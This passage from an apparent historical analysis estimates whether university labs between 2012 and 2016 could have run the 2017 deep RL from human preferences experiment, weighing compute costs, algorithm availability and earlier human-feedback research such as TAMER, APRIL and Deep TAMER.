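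A complete desktop computer of the period was also fast enough. Babaeizadeh and colleagues tested one with a GTX 980 graphics card and a processor that Intel had introduced in 2012. It ran their version of A3C at 728 steps a second. At that rate, 50 million steps would take 19 hours. Without the graphics card, it ran at 116 steps a second, and the same run would take five days.

A lab could also rent machines from Amazon. From late 2011, a 16-core machine cost $2.40 an hour, or about $58 a day. A smaller machine with a GPU cost $0.65 an hour (about $16 a day) from November 2013, and a machine with a K80 chip cost $0.90 an hour (about $22 a day) from September 2016. Even in 2012, a lab could have rented a day of computing for about twice the $25 that an Atari run cost in 2017.

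### When the simulators, algorithms and software appeared

| Date | Part | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 (journal version June 2013) | Arcade Learning Environment, the Atari simulator | University of Alberta |
| October 2012 | MuJoCo, the robot simulator | University of Washington |
| December 2013 | DQN, first paper | DeepMind |
| February 2015 | DQN, longer paper and code | DeepMind |
| February 2015 | TRPO | Berkeley |
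| November 2015 | TensorFlow | Google |
| February 2016 | A3C | DeepMind and the University of Montreal |
| April 2016 | Gym | OpenAI |

Universities produced both simulators and TRPO, and a Montreal researcher helped develop A3C. The two remaining tools, TensorFlow and Gym, came from companies, but a lab could have done without them. Before TensorFlow, researchers wrote neural networks in Theano, which came from Montreal, or in Torch, which DeepMind used for DQN. Without Gym, a lab would have had to connect its program to each simulator separately and write some of the robot tasks itself, which would have been tedious but required no new research.

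MuJoCo, the physics simulator, was the only part with a licence fee. Schulman and colleagues thank two of its developers, Emanuel Todorov and Yuval Tassa, for providing it, which suggests the Berkeley group got its copy directly from them. Todorov's company, Roboti, later sold yearly licences. A non-commercial licence cost roughly $500 per person, so a group of five would have paid about $2,500 a year. The fee was a nuisance for students, but small compared with one salary. Labs that wanted to avoid it could use free physics engines such as ODE, which dates from 2001, though they would have had to rebuild the simulated robots.

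### What Berkeley could do in early 2015

TRPO is the strongest evidence that a university could have run the experiments early. A university group invented it and tested it on both kinds of task that the 2017 study later used, simulated robots in MuJoCo and the same seven Atari games. The group kept the same limit on how much each update could change the policy, so the algorithm needed little tuning from one task to the next.

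With TRPO, the three robots learned to swim, hop and walk. Schulman and colleagues also tested several older algorithms, and averaged five runs of each algorithm. Natural gradient, which dates from 2002, did well at balancing a pole and at swimming, but the hopping and walking robots it trained never learned to move forward. Two methods that search for good network settings by trial and error, without calculating which way to adjust them, did poorly on the larger problems. According to the team, no one had previously used a general-purpose method to teach robots all these movements from scratch. Before TRPO, a lab with MuJoCo could probably have used human comparisons to teach a robot to balance a pole or swim, but hopping and walking needed a better algorithm.

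The robot runs were short:

| Robot | Simulator steps | Time, ordinary version | Time, branching version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 10 million | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Hopper | 200 million | 35 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Walker | 200 million | 100 minutes | 40 minutes |

The ordinary version of TRPO learns from normal attempts at the task. The branching version, called "vine" in the paper, also returns the simulator to chosen moments and tries several actions from each. Each step count is the published number of steps per update multiplied by the 200 updates in a run.

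The times almost certainly refer to whole runs, as the Atari times in the same appendix do. If they referred to single updates, one Walker run would take two weeks, and the team could hardly have averaged results over five runs for each algorithm. At 100 minutes each, the roughly 410 robot runs in the 2017 study would take 28 days on one such computer, or about three days on ten. The reward predictors for these tasks are tiny and would add little time.

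Atari took much longer, about 30 hours per game on the 16-core computer. The ordinary version collected 100,000 steps for each of its 500 updates, or 50 million in total, the same as a 2017 run. That is about 460 steps a second, or four-fifths of the 2017 speed. But the policy network was much smaller, with 33,500 parameters compared with about 1.7 million in the 2017 network, going by its layer sizes.

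The scores were respectable but uneven:

| Game | Human expert | DQN, 2013 | Michigan, 2014 | TRPO, ordinary | TRPO, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −3 | 20 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Qbert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,909 | 788 |
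| SpaceInvaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568 | 450 |

The ordinary version of TRPO beat DQN on Enduro, Pong and Seaquest, and did about as well on Qbert and SpaceInvaders. It did badly on BeamRider and Breakout. A group testing human comparisons with TRPO would have been wise to avoid those two games, because an agent that fails with the true reward can't be used to test whether the comparisons work.

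Enduro, on the other hand, might have gone better with TRPO than it did in 2017. TRPO scored 535 on that game, while the A3C agents in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* scored about −82 even after four days of training, so they had learned nothing useful. The A3C agents began from positions in human games, which makes the scores hard to compare exactly, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

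Each TRPO score comes from a single run. Schulman and colleagues warn that results vary substantially between runs and say they "could not obtain error statistics due to time constraints". That they couldn't repeat the runs counts against the idea that a university could easily have run the 2017 study. Running two versions on seven games once each takes 17.5 days on one computer. Running each version five times per game would have required 56 more runs, which would take 70 days on one computer or about a week on ten. Either the group didn't have ten machines free, or it had less than a week left before a deadline. A group in that position could still have run a larger study, but only by making it the lab's main project for some months.

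### Michigan's Atari players and early copies of DQN

In 2014, before TRPO came out, Guo, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan beat DQN on Atari. They combined a slow planning program with a fast neural network in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*.

The planner chooses an action by running the simulator forward many times from the current position and comparing the resulting scores. This takes seconds per action, far too slow for normal play. The researchers recorded the planner's choices over 800 plays of each game and trained a network with DQN's design to imitate them. The network could then choose an action in a ten-thousandth of a second. In the best version, the partly trained network played some of the games and the researchers recorded what the planner would have done in each position, so the training examples included situations that the network's own play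 led to.

For each title, collecting the 800 games took "a few days on a recent multicore computer". The paper doesn't name the machine or mention a GPU, but the group's reply to the reviewers at NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, gives some idea of its computing capacity. A reviewer suggested training the network on the scores that followed each action instead of on the planner's estimates. According to the reply, which is on the NeurIPS website, the group tested this on all seven titles within the week allowed for replies, reusing the games it had already recorded. So by mid-2014 at least one university lab could train DQN-sized networks for all seven titles in a few days.

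However, the Michigan method would have been a poor basis for learning from human comparisons. The planner needs a reward for every step it simulates, which was practical because reading the game's own score takes almost no computation. For most games, the paper gives 10,000 simulated continuations per decision, each up to 300 steps long, and the reply to reviewers gives 1,000. Even with 1,000, a learned reward predictor would have to judge up to 300,000 steps per decision. At 6.5 million operations per judgment, the computation in a whole 2017 run would cover only 5,000 to 10,000 decisions, or 6 to 11 minutes of play.

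A lab that wanted to learn from comparisons in 2014 would therefore have had to reproduce DQN. DeepMind published its first paper without code, and anyone who writes such a program from a description faces the kind of silent bugs that delayed Rahtz by months. DeepMind released its code for non-commercial use in February 2015, and by mid-2015 several university groups had DQN running. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a June 2015 report by Kevin Chavez and two others at Stanford on running DQN across several machines. In July, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin published a version with a memory.

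### How long the Atari runs would have taken

DQN's main drawback was slow training. Training an agent for one game took eight days on a K40, a professional GPU from late 2013, and DeepMind trained some improved versions for up to ten days. DeepMind first sped up training by using more hardware, but its Gorila system still needed four days on about 130 machines, which few universities could have spared. A3C then made the extra hardware unnecessary. After one day of training on 16 processor cores, its average score relative to human players across 57 games was nearly three times DQN's.

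Much of the difference comes from how often each algorithm reuses its experience. DQN keeps the last million steps in memory, which takes about 7 gigabytes if each picture is stored once. After every four new steps, it trains on 32 of these, or eight for each new one. A3C trains on each step once and then discards it.

The table shows how long the 2017 study's roughly 196 Atari runs would take on ten machines, and how long the smaller study of 21 runs would take on two machines. Each machine does one run at a time.

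| Algorithm and hardware | Available from | One run | 196 runs, ten machines | 21 runs, two machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one K40 GPU | 2013–2015 | 8–10 days | 160–200 days | 88–110 days |
| TRPO, 16 cores | February 2015 | 30 hours | 25 days | 14 days |
| A3C, 16 cores | February 2016 | 1–4 days | 20–80 days | 11–44 days |
| A3C, desktop with GTX 980 | late 2016 | 19 hours | 16 days | 9 days |

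With DQN, the full set of experiments would occupy ten GPUs for five to seven months, even if nothing went wrong. With TRPO, it would take less than a month.

These times don't include training the reward predictors, which all but 21 of the 196 runs need. Rahtz's pace of 33 hours for 50 million steps, with one predictor and no GPU, suggests the extra work is manageable. A lab with GPUs could also train the predictors on them while the CPUs ran the games. Even if the predictors doubled the length of each TRPO run, the full set would take 50 days on ten machines.

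Failed and exploratory runs would add more than this. If they used one to five times as much computing as the published runs, as estimated earlier, a full TRPO study would take 50 to 300 days on ten machines. The low figure assumes that the predictors add no time, and the high one assumes that they double the length of every run. The smaller study would take about a week to a month and a half on the same machines. A university lab could therefore have done the smaller study comfortably in 2015, and the full one if it could wait up to ten months for the results.

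All these estimates assume that the lab uses a published algorithm with its published settings. Developing a new algorithm takes far more computing. To test how sensitive A3C and three related algorithms were to their settings, DeepMind trained each one 50 times on each of five games, for a total of 1,000 runs. At a day per run, ten machines would have needed more than three months for that test alone. When the algorithms were published therefore matters more than when the hardware became available.

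### Whether the older algorithms could cope with a changing reward

An algorithm that works with a game's score might still fail with a reward predictor, because the predictor's rewards change as the predictor learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose A2C and TRPO, which are both policy-gradient methods. They cite 2016 work on imitation learning by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon as evidence that such methods work better when rewards change. A lab in 2014 or 2015 would have had to discover this itself.

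DQN looks like the harder case. It learns a value $Q$ for each action in each situation, meaning the total reward it expects to follow. To update the value of an action, it looks up a stored step and moves the value towards

$$r + 0.99 \times \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for that step and the second term is the best value available in the next situation, $s'$. With a learned reward, both parts can be out of date. The $r$ in memory may come from a predictor that has since changed its mind, and $Q$ adds up many rewards of the same kind. At about 580 steps a second, a memory of a million steps reaches back half an hour. At DQN's own speed of roughly 60 to 70 steps a second, it reaches back about four hours.

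Ibarz and colleagues solved the first problem by not storing rewards. Whenever the agent took old steps from memory, the current predictor recalculated their rewards. The values still lagged behind, but the team kept the predictor fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, which gave the agent a chance to catch up. Recalculating took at least eight predictor passes for every new step instead of one, although the team used a single predictor where the 2017 system used three.

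They compared their results with those of the 2017 study, in each case with synthetic labels and no demonstrations from experts:

| Game | DQN variant, 6,800 labels | DQN variant, 3,400 labels | 2017 agents, 5,500 labels | 2017 agents, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
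| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither algorithm is better overall. The DQN variant scores clearly higher on Breakout and Enduro and clearly lower on BeamRider. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward learning works about equally well with two very different algorithms, and the scores support that, so a changing reward is evidently no reason to rule out DQN.

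A lab in 2014 could not have used this variant, because it includes three improvements that DeepMind published between September and November 2015. One reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values, one replays the most surprising steps more often, and one changes the network's design. Of the improved versions listed in the A3C paper, the best had a median score of 128% relative to human players when trained with true rewards, against 48% for the original DQN. The original would probably have learned from comparisons too, since recalculating the rewards doesn't depend on any of the improvements. It would have learned less well, and its overestimates could do more harm when the rewards themselves contain errors. No experiment here tests the 2013 algorithm with a learned reward.

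The variant was also slow. People labelled new clips about every six hours, and in that time the agent took about 1.2 million steps, so a run of 50 million steps lasted about ten days, even in 2018. DQN on its own took a similar eight to ten days. A group relying on DQN would have waited a week and a half to learn whether an idea worked, and one machine would have completed about 35 runs a year.

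TRPO is better suited to a learned reward. In the Berkeley Atari experiments, it collected 100,000 steps in about three and a half minutes, made one update, and discarded the steps. A program can apply the latest predictor to the whole batch just before the update, so the rewards are never out of date. For its robot tasks, the 2017 team had to adjust only TRPO's entropy bonus, a technique Ronald Williams and Jing Peng had proposed in 1991. None of these studies combined TRPO with human comparisons on Atari, so the combination would probably have worked, but they did not demonstrate it.

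### The verdict for each year

| Year | Atari | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Not feasible. The simulator and adequate GPUs existed, but no algorithm could train a deep network to play from the screen. | Feasible for balancing and perhaps swimming. An algorithm for hopping and walking was missing. |
| 2013 | Not feasible. DQN appeared only in December. | As in 2012. |
| 2014 | Just feasible for a small study. Public DQN code, a faster algorithm and any evidence about changing rewards were missing. | As in 2012. |
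| 2015 | Feasible from February, with TRPO or DeepMind's DQN code. Public TRPO code and evidence about changing rewards were missing. | Feasible from February at Berkeley, and elsewhere for a group able to write TRPO itself. Ready-made tasks were missing. |
| 2016 | Feasible at full scale. A3C, TensorFlow and Gym were all available by April. | Feasible at full scale, with public TRPO code and ready-made tasks. |

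The entry for Atari in 2014 is the most doubtful. A group would have had to implement DQN from a short paper, work out that stored rewards go out of date, and wait eight to ten days for each result. With ten GPUs, the 21 runs of the small study would take about a month once everything worked, but getting to that point could easily have taken a year, and by then TRPO and the DQN code would have been released.

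Of the 2017 experiments, the robot tasks are the clearest example of work a university lab could have done in 2015. Each task needed only 700 comparisons, ran in minutes or hours on ordinary processors, and used the TRPO algorithm with one small change. By February 2015, 28 months before the preference paper appeared, Berkeley had TRPO, a copy of MuJoCo and working versions of three of the eight robots. It would still have had to build the reward predictor, the labelling site and the connection between them, but its TRPO team was capable of building all three.

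## What academic groups did with human feedback before 2017, and why none ran this experiment

By February 2015, Berkeley had the algorithm and the simulator for the robot experiments. Between 2009 and 2016, university groups in Texas, Paris, Oregon and Darmstadt published systems that trained agents on people's judgments. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2017 announcement that others had explored the idea before. But the university groups worked on much smaller tasks, and none used a deep network to predict the reward.

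### Learning from scores and rankings, 2009 to 2016

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced TAMER in 2009. A person watches the agent and gives it positive or negative scores as it acts. The agent learns to predict these scores and always takes the action with the highest predicted score. Knox and Stone tested it with real people on Tetris and on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their reward model was linear, meaning it multiplied a list of hand-chosen measurements by adjustable weights and added up the results.

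TAMER learns quickly because it doesn't plan ahead. It treats a person's score as a judgment of both an action and its likely consequences, so it never has to discover long-term consequences by trial and error. The drawback is that the person has to watch the agent while it learns.

A group near Paris used rankings instead of scores. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe a robot that demonstrates a behaviour, learns how an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and then looks for a better one. They tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

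The next version aimed to need fewer rankings. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, sort the robot's sensor and motor readings into $D$ kinds of situation. They describe each demonstration by the fraction of time $u_i$ that the robot spent in situation $i$, and value it at

$$J = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_Du_D.$$

The weights $w_i$ are unknown, and each ranking narrows them down. Suppose a robot spends 80% of one demonstration moving freely and 20% touching a wall, and splits its time equally between the two in another demonstration. If the expert prefers the first, then $0.8w_1 + 0.2w_2 > 0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2$, which simplifies to $w_1 > w_2$. The program has learned from one answer that moving freely is worth more than touching the wall.

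The program also chooses what to demonstrate next by how good its best behaviour will be, on average, after the expert answers. Suppose the best demonstration so far is worth 2, and a new behaviour is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. The program keeps the better of the two once the expert has answered, so demonstrating the new behaviour leaves it with 2.5 on average. A behaviour certain to be worth 2.2 would leave it with less, so the program demonstrates the risky one.

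The team tested this on mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent sets a drug dose each month for a year. About 15 rankings were enough to match a method that learned from an expert's demonstration. A program, rather than a person, made these rankings by applying a fixed rule, such as preferring the car that reached the top sooner, so that other researchers could reproduce the results. The team averaged 101 runs, so a person replacing the program would have had to make about 1,500 rankings per task.

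The reward model in these experiments was linear, but the policies were already tiny neural networks, with 37 parameters for the car task and 397 for the treatment task.

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues allowed for human mistakes. They assumed that a person always answers correctly when one demonstration is better by more than a margin $\delta$. For a smaller difference $z$, the probability of a correct answer is $(\delta + z)/2\delta$, so it is 50% for two equally good demonstrations and 75% for a difference of half the margin. The 2017 team also allowed for careless answers when the difference is obvious. The Paris group kept its linear model and reported solving standard test problems in "a handful of interactions" and training Nao, a small humanoid robot.

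Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University asked questions closer to the 2017 team's. In 2012, their program learned four standard control tasks from comparisons of short clips, and Christiano and colleagues write that their own way of collecting feedback closely follows this work. But the Oregon team assumed that the reward measures how close the agent comes to an unknown ideal policy, which is itself a linear function of hand-coded features. They used a statistical model of a person to make the comparisons. They also started both clips in each comparison from the same situation, which requires a simulator that can be reset at will.

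In 2014, Christian Daniel and colleagues in Darmstadt taught a robot to grasp objects. They asked a person to rate selected attempts with a number and fitted the ratings with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Christiano and colleagues cite them for using uncertainty to choose questions. In 2016, Christian Wirth and colleagues, also in Darmstadt, published a method that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. It limits how far the policy can change in each update, much as TRPO does, but they used it on small control problems.

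### COACH and Deep TAMER

Two systems with university researchers on their teams appeared within a few months of the preference paper, one before and one after, and both relied on scores.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, January 2017) introduced COACH, which has no reward model. COACH changes the policy directly, using the person's score where A2C would use the advantage. One of the researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Each took less than two minutes. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it learned each behaviour within about 3,600 decisions. The team had designed the robot's image measurements by hand, based on the colours of the two objects in the room.

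MacGlashan and colleagues also showed that people's scores are awkward to use as a reward, because people score the same action differently depending on the behaviour they have seen before it. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by scoring each step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. Everyone saw it take the same mediocre route in its last attempt, but its earlier attempts were bad for some people, mediocre for others and good for the rest. The first step of the last attempt received an average score of 9.8 from people who had seen bad attempts, −18.3 from those who had seen mediocre ones, and −10.8 from those who had seen good ones.

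People were evidently scoring the dog against what they had come to expect of it. A reward predictor trained on such scores would receive contradictory data as the agent improved. Comparisons avoid much of this problem, because the person judges two clips against each other.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) followed in September. It replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep network, which learned to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen. The team came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin, and included Peter Stone.

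Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15, typically giving about 1,000 scores as feedback. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert player after 15. A consumer laptop was enough to run the training. At the minimum wage, 15 minutes of a trainer's time costs $1.81, compared with $36 for a 2017 Atari run.

The network could learn this fast because most of it was trained beforehand, without human help, to compress pictures from random play into 100 numbers. Only a small network on top had to learn from people. The program also stored every score and reused it. It applied each score to the actions of the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds, because people tended to wait and see how many pins fell.

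Deep TAMER trained on Bowling for 15 minutes, which at 20 steps a second is about 18,000 steps, compared with 50 million in a 2017 Atari run. But this comparison overstates Deep TAMER's efficiency, because Bowling suits a program that doesn't plan ahead. A person can judge a throw within seconds. The team tried no other game because human data was hard to get.

| Study | Task | Reward model | Judgments | Who gave them |
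|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | Tetris, mountain car | Linear | Scores during play | People |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Robot in a maze, two interacting robots | Linear | Rankings of whole demonstrations | Probably a program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car, cancer treatment | Linear | About 15 rankings of whole demonstrations | A program |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Four control tasks | Closeness to an ideal policy | Comparisons of short clips | A program |
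| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Test problems, Nao robot | Linear | A handful of rankings | Probably a program, and a person for the robot |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Grasping | Gaussian process | Ratings of selected attempts | People |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Small control tasks | Statistical estimate | Comparisons of whole trajectories | Probably a program |
| COACH, 2017 | Five robot behaviours | None | Scores for under two minutes | One of the researchers |
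| Deep TAMER, 2017 | Atari Bowling | Deep network | About 1,000 scores | Nine people |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Robots and Atari games | Deep network | 700 to 5,500 comparisons of short clips | Contractors and researchers |

### What the 2017 team changed

Christiano and colleagues write that their method of learning a reward from people follows the same basic approach as the Paris group's papers of 2012 and 2014. They describe their key contribution as scaling that approach up to deep reinforcement learning.

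The most obvious change is the reward model. The Paris group's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, and a linear function of hand-coded features could describe what the expert wanted. The 2017 robots have dozens, and no one had prepared features for the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues included Pendulum, the simplest of their eight robot tasks, because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier work.

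People in the 2017 experiments were also asked different questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that it used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group but less than ten times the human time, which implies that each answer took less than a tenth as long. The number of comparisons is easy to check: 700 is 47 times the 15 rankings in *APRIL*, and 5,500 is about 370 times. The time estimate is harder to check, because the rankings in *APRIL* came from a program and took no human time.

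Short clips also had precedents besides the Oregon work. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues suggested that an expert might like or dislike only part of a trajectory, and proposed learning preferences over fragments as a next step. Two years later, Akrour and colleagues wrote that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, while the Oregon team's short ones require someone who knows which starting situations are worth examining. The 2017 team avoided the need for such a person by cutting clips from whatever the agent was doing. As a result, the two clips in a pair usually started in different situations, which made the answers harder to interpret, but contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm still gave useful answers.

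In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024), Akrour, the Paris group's lead author, lists several "concessions" that the 2017 team made to use deep networks. The main one is that the program no longer calculates which behaviour would be most informative to show, but picks from clips that the agent has already produced.

The concession was probably unavoidable. The 2012 method solves a new optimisation problem before each question, which is manageable when the policy has 37 adjustable numbers and the expert answers 15 questions. If every question required a day-long Atari run, 5,500 questions would take 15 years. A group trying to ask as few questions as possible could reasonably have concluded that deep reinforcement learning was impractical. The 2017 team instead accepted questions that improved the predictor only slightly, because each answer cost about 0.7 cents.

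### Computing cost and scarce skills

A mistaken belief about hardware may have kept universities from running this experiment. Warnell and colleagues write that the preference method is possible only "with access to extremely powerful hardware", but one rented machine at about $25 a day was enough, and Berkeley researchers had trained Atari agents on a single computer two years earlier. The remark is better evidence of what researchers believed about the cost than of the cost itself.

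Deep TAMER is a reason to doubt that computing was the obstacle. It needed a laptop, the Atari simulator and standard methods for training a network. It chose the action with the best predicted score, so it didn't need DQN, TRPO or any other deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. A university could have attempted a very similar system in 2013, but no one published one until 2017.

A shortage of skilled people is a more plausible explanation. Even in 2024, Akrour describes deep reinforcement learning as slow and often unreliable, with results that vary widely between seeds and performance that can suddenly collapse. Rahtz needed eight months to get the preference method working, even though he started from published A2C code. A lab in 2015 would have had less to start from, and companies were hiring the people who could have helped. By 2016 John Schulman, first author on the TRPO paper, was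 at OpenAI, where he helped write Gym.

But a shortage of skills doesn't explain why Texas didn't run the experiment. Stone had introduced TAMER with Knox in 2009, and in July 2015 he and Matthew Hausknecht published a version of DQN with a memory. From then on, Stone had current or former students who between them knew both learning from human feedback and deep reinforcement learning. Deep TAMER came out two years later and used scores rather than comparisons.

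### Robots that could afford only a few trials

Much of the earlier work was on real robots, which can't practise for 50 million steps. At the TurtleBot's 30 decisions a second, that would take 19 days without a break. The simulated Hopper practised its backflip for about 70 hours, and a physical robot would have spent much of that time falling over.

The Paris group avoided simulators on purpose. Akrour and colleagues describe their 2011 method as "simulator-free", and *APRIL* explains that they had swarms of robots in mind, for which simulation was too slow and too inaccurate. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, calls its approach "frugal" and tests it on a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Researchers with these aims had no reason to want a method that needs hundreds of hours of practice and thousands of answers from people.

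The preference for few judgments outlasted the 2017 paper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks that learn from the screen in the 3D game Minecraft, and several of its additions help keep the amount of human feedback low. Akrour still considers 500 or more judgments unrealistic. He wants to help farmers plan when to plant, water and fertilise according to their own priorities. One farmer won't answer thousands of questions, and contractors' answers wouldn't reflect that farmer's priorities.

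The best explanation for why the groups already working on human feedback didn't run this experiment is that they had a different goal, and by its standards the 2017 method looks wasteful. That doesn't explain why the deep reinforcement-learning groups at Berkeley and Michigan didn't run it, since they used simulators every day. But their tasks came with a reward, which they needed to compare their algorithms with other people's. Replacing it with human judgments would have made their results worse and harder to compare, so they had no reason to do it unless they wanted to study learning from those judgments.

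### Academic rewards

Perhaps universities gave too little credit for scaling up an old idea. A class presentation from a 2023 robot-learning course at the University of Texas at Austin says that the preference paper applied deep reinforcement learning to prior ideas and that "the algorithmic contribution is not significant". If reviewers thought the same way, a doctoral student would have taken a risk by running the experiment.

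One set of slides is weak evidence, and publication records suggest instead that a student could have expected to publish a smaller version of the 2017 study. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the preference paper. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published Deep TAMER, whose contribution was also to put a deep network into an existing method.

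The full version was less worthwhile for a student, because it took some 600 runs, a labelling website and a group of contractors, and much of that work would have earned no extra credit. It also required someone to keep working on the topic. Akrour completed his doctorate on learning from preferences in 2014, then spent more than six years in Darmstadt with Jan Peters and Gerhard Neumann, who co-wrote the Daniel and Wirth papers. Few groups in the world knew more about the subject, yet the research topics he lists for those years are entropy regularisation (rewarding an agent for keeping its choices varied) and robotics. People change topics for many reasons, so this shows only that the expertise existed and was used on other topics.

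### Theorists and the belief that it was impractical

AI safety researchers had the strongest motive to run this experiment. They wanted to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and they would accept paying for thousands of answers if the method would work for much more capable systems.

Christiano was writing about training AI on human evaluations by 2015, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley working on learning theory. Berkeley therefore had TRPO, the MuJoCo simulator and a person with the idea that year. There is no sign that he and the TRPO team considered the experiment together then. In 2016 he, Amodei, Schulman and three others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about practical safety research. The experiment began after he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017.

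Christiano explains the delay by saying that people thought the approach was hopeless. He recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many of those working on safety, believed it was impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that might arise if it worked. He considered using only synthetic labels until Amodei, his manager, convinced him that using real people would make the result more compelling. He describes the project as surprisingly successful, and Leike remembers thinking it was more likely to fail than succeed.

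These recollections come from people whose project succeeded, and who may remember more doubt than there was. But the recollections fit the evidence from before the result was known. The Paris group was trying to get by with a couple of dozen rankings. Anyone who assumed that a person had to score every step would have concluded that human feedback was far too expensive for deep reinforcement learning, and no one could be sure beforehand that a learned reward would change that.

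Schulman likewise told Manke, in an interview for UC Berkeley, that papers on the idea had existed "for a while", but that the 2017 paper was the first to resemble later practice. He attributes the paper to the wish of OpenAI's safety team to align models with human preferences. That team was small and worked alongside people who could train deep agents. Theory alone can't have been the barrier, since a theorist led the work. The field had lacked a project that brought the two kinds of researcher together.

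### Whether someone else would soon have done it

COACH, the preference paper and Deep TAMER came out within nine months. Warnell and colleagues cite the preference paper in Deep TAMER, but their study involved at least 18 human trainers, nine for Deep TAMER and nine for the original TAMER, so they had probably begun it before June 2017. Several groups were therefore working toward combining deep networks with human feedback at the same time. If OpenAI and DeepMind had not run their experiment, a university might well have trained a deep agent from comparisons within another year or two.

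Researchers have since argued over whether companies would have adopted the method for language models without OpenAI's early work. Christiano thinks they would have eventually, once it mattered commercially. A critic replied, soon after ChatGPT's release, that no other lab focused on building more capable AI had set up its own version, apart from Anthropic, which largely consisted of the same people.

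That argument concerns companies in the early 2020s, which had far more money than a university lab in 2015 and a published method to copy. If the critic is right, even an affordable, well-documented method can go unused for years, and the gap between 2015 and 2017 would need no special explanation.

### The hindsight objection

The experiment was cheap only for a lab that already knew which design to use. A lab in 2015 that wanted to train deep agents from human judgments could have asked for scores, demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. It could have compared whole trajectories, single frames or clips, and collected the answers at the start or throughout training. Some of these choices would have failed, and a lab that collected all its labels at the start and tried nothing else, for example, would probably have decided that the idea didn't work.

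Suppose only one of five plausible designs worked. If each took a graduate student six months to try at $5,000 a month, trying them in random order would cost $90,000 on average and $150,000 at worst. Both sums fall within the $40,000 to $180,000 that graduate students would have cost for the whole successful project. The objection therefore defeats any argument based on the $61 price of a single run. It also somewhat weakens arguments based on the discovery cost, which includes the failed runs of one project but not the other projects a lab might have chosen.

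However, a lab in 2015 would have had published work to guide it, including the comparison of short clips, the use of uncertainty to choose questions, and the cycle of demonstrating, asking and learning. The Paris group had even named trajectory fragments as a next step.

A lab could also have tested different designs quickly on the simulated robots, where synthetic labels cost nothing. A Hopper run with TRPO took 35 minutes on Berkeley's computer, so ten designs with five runs each would have taken 29 hours. A student with a working program could have tested them all over a weekend, and the lab would have known which design to use before paying anyone to label a clip.

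Trial and error was slower on Atari. At 30 hours per run, testing ten designs with three runs each would have occupied one computer for more than five weeks. A single hidden bug of the kind that delayed Rahtz could have made every run fail.
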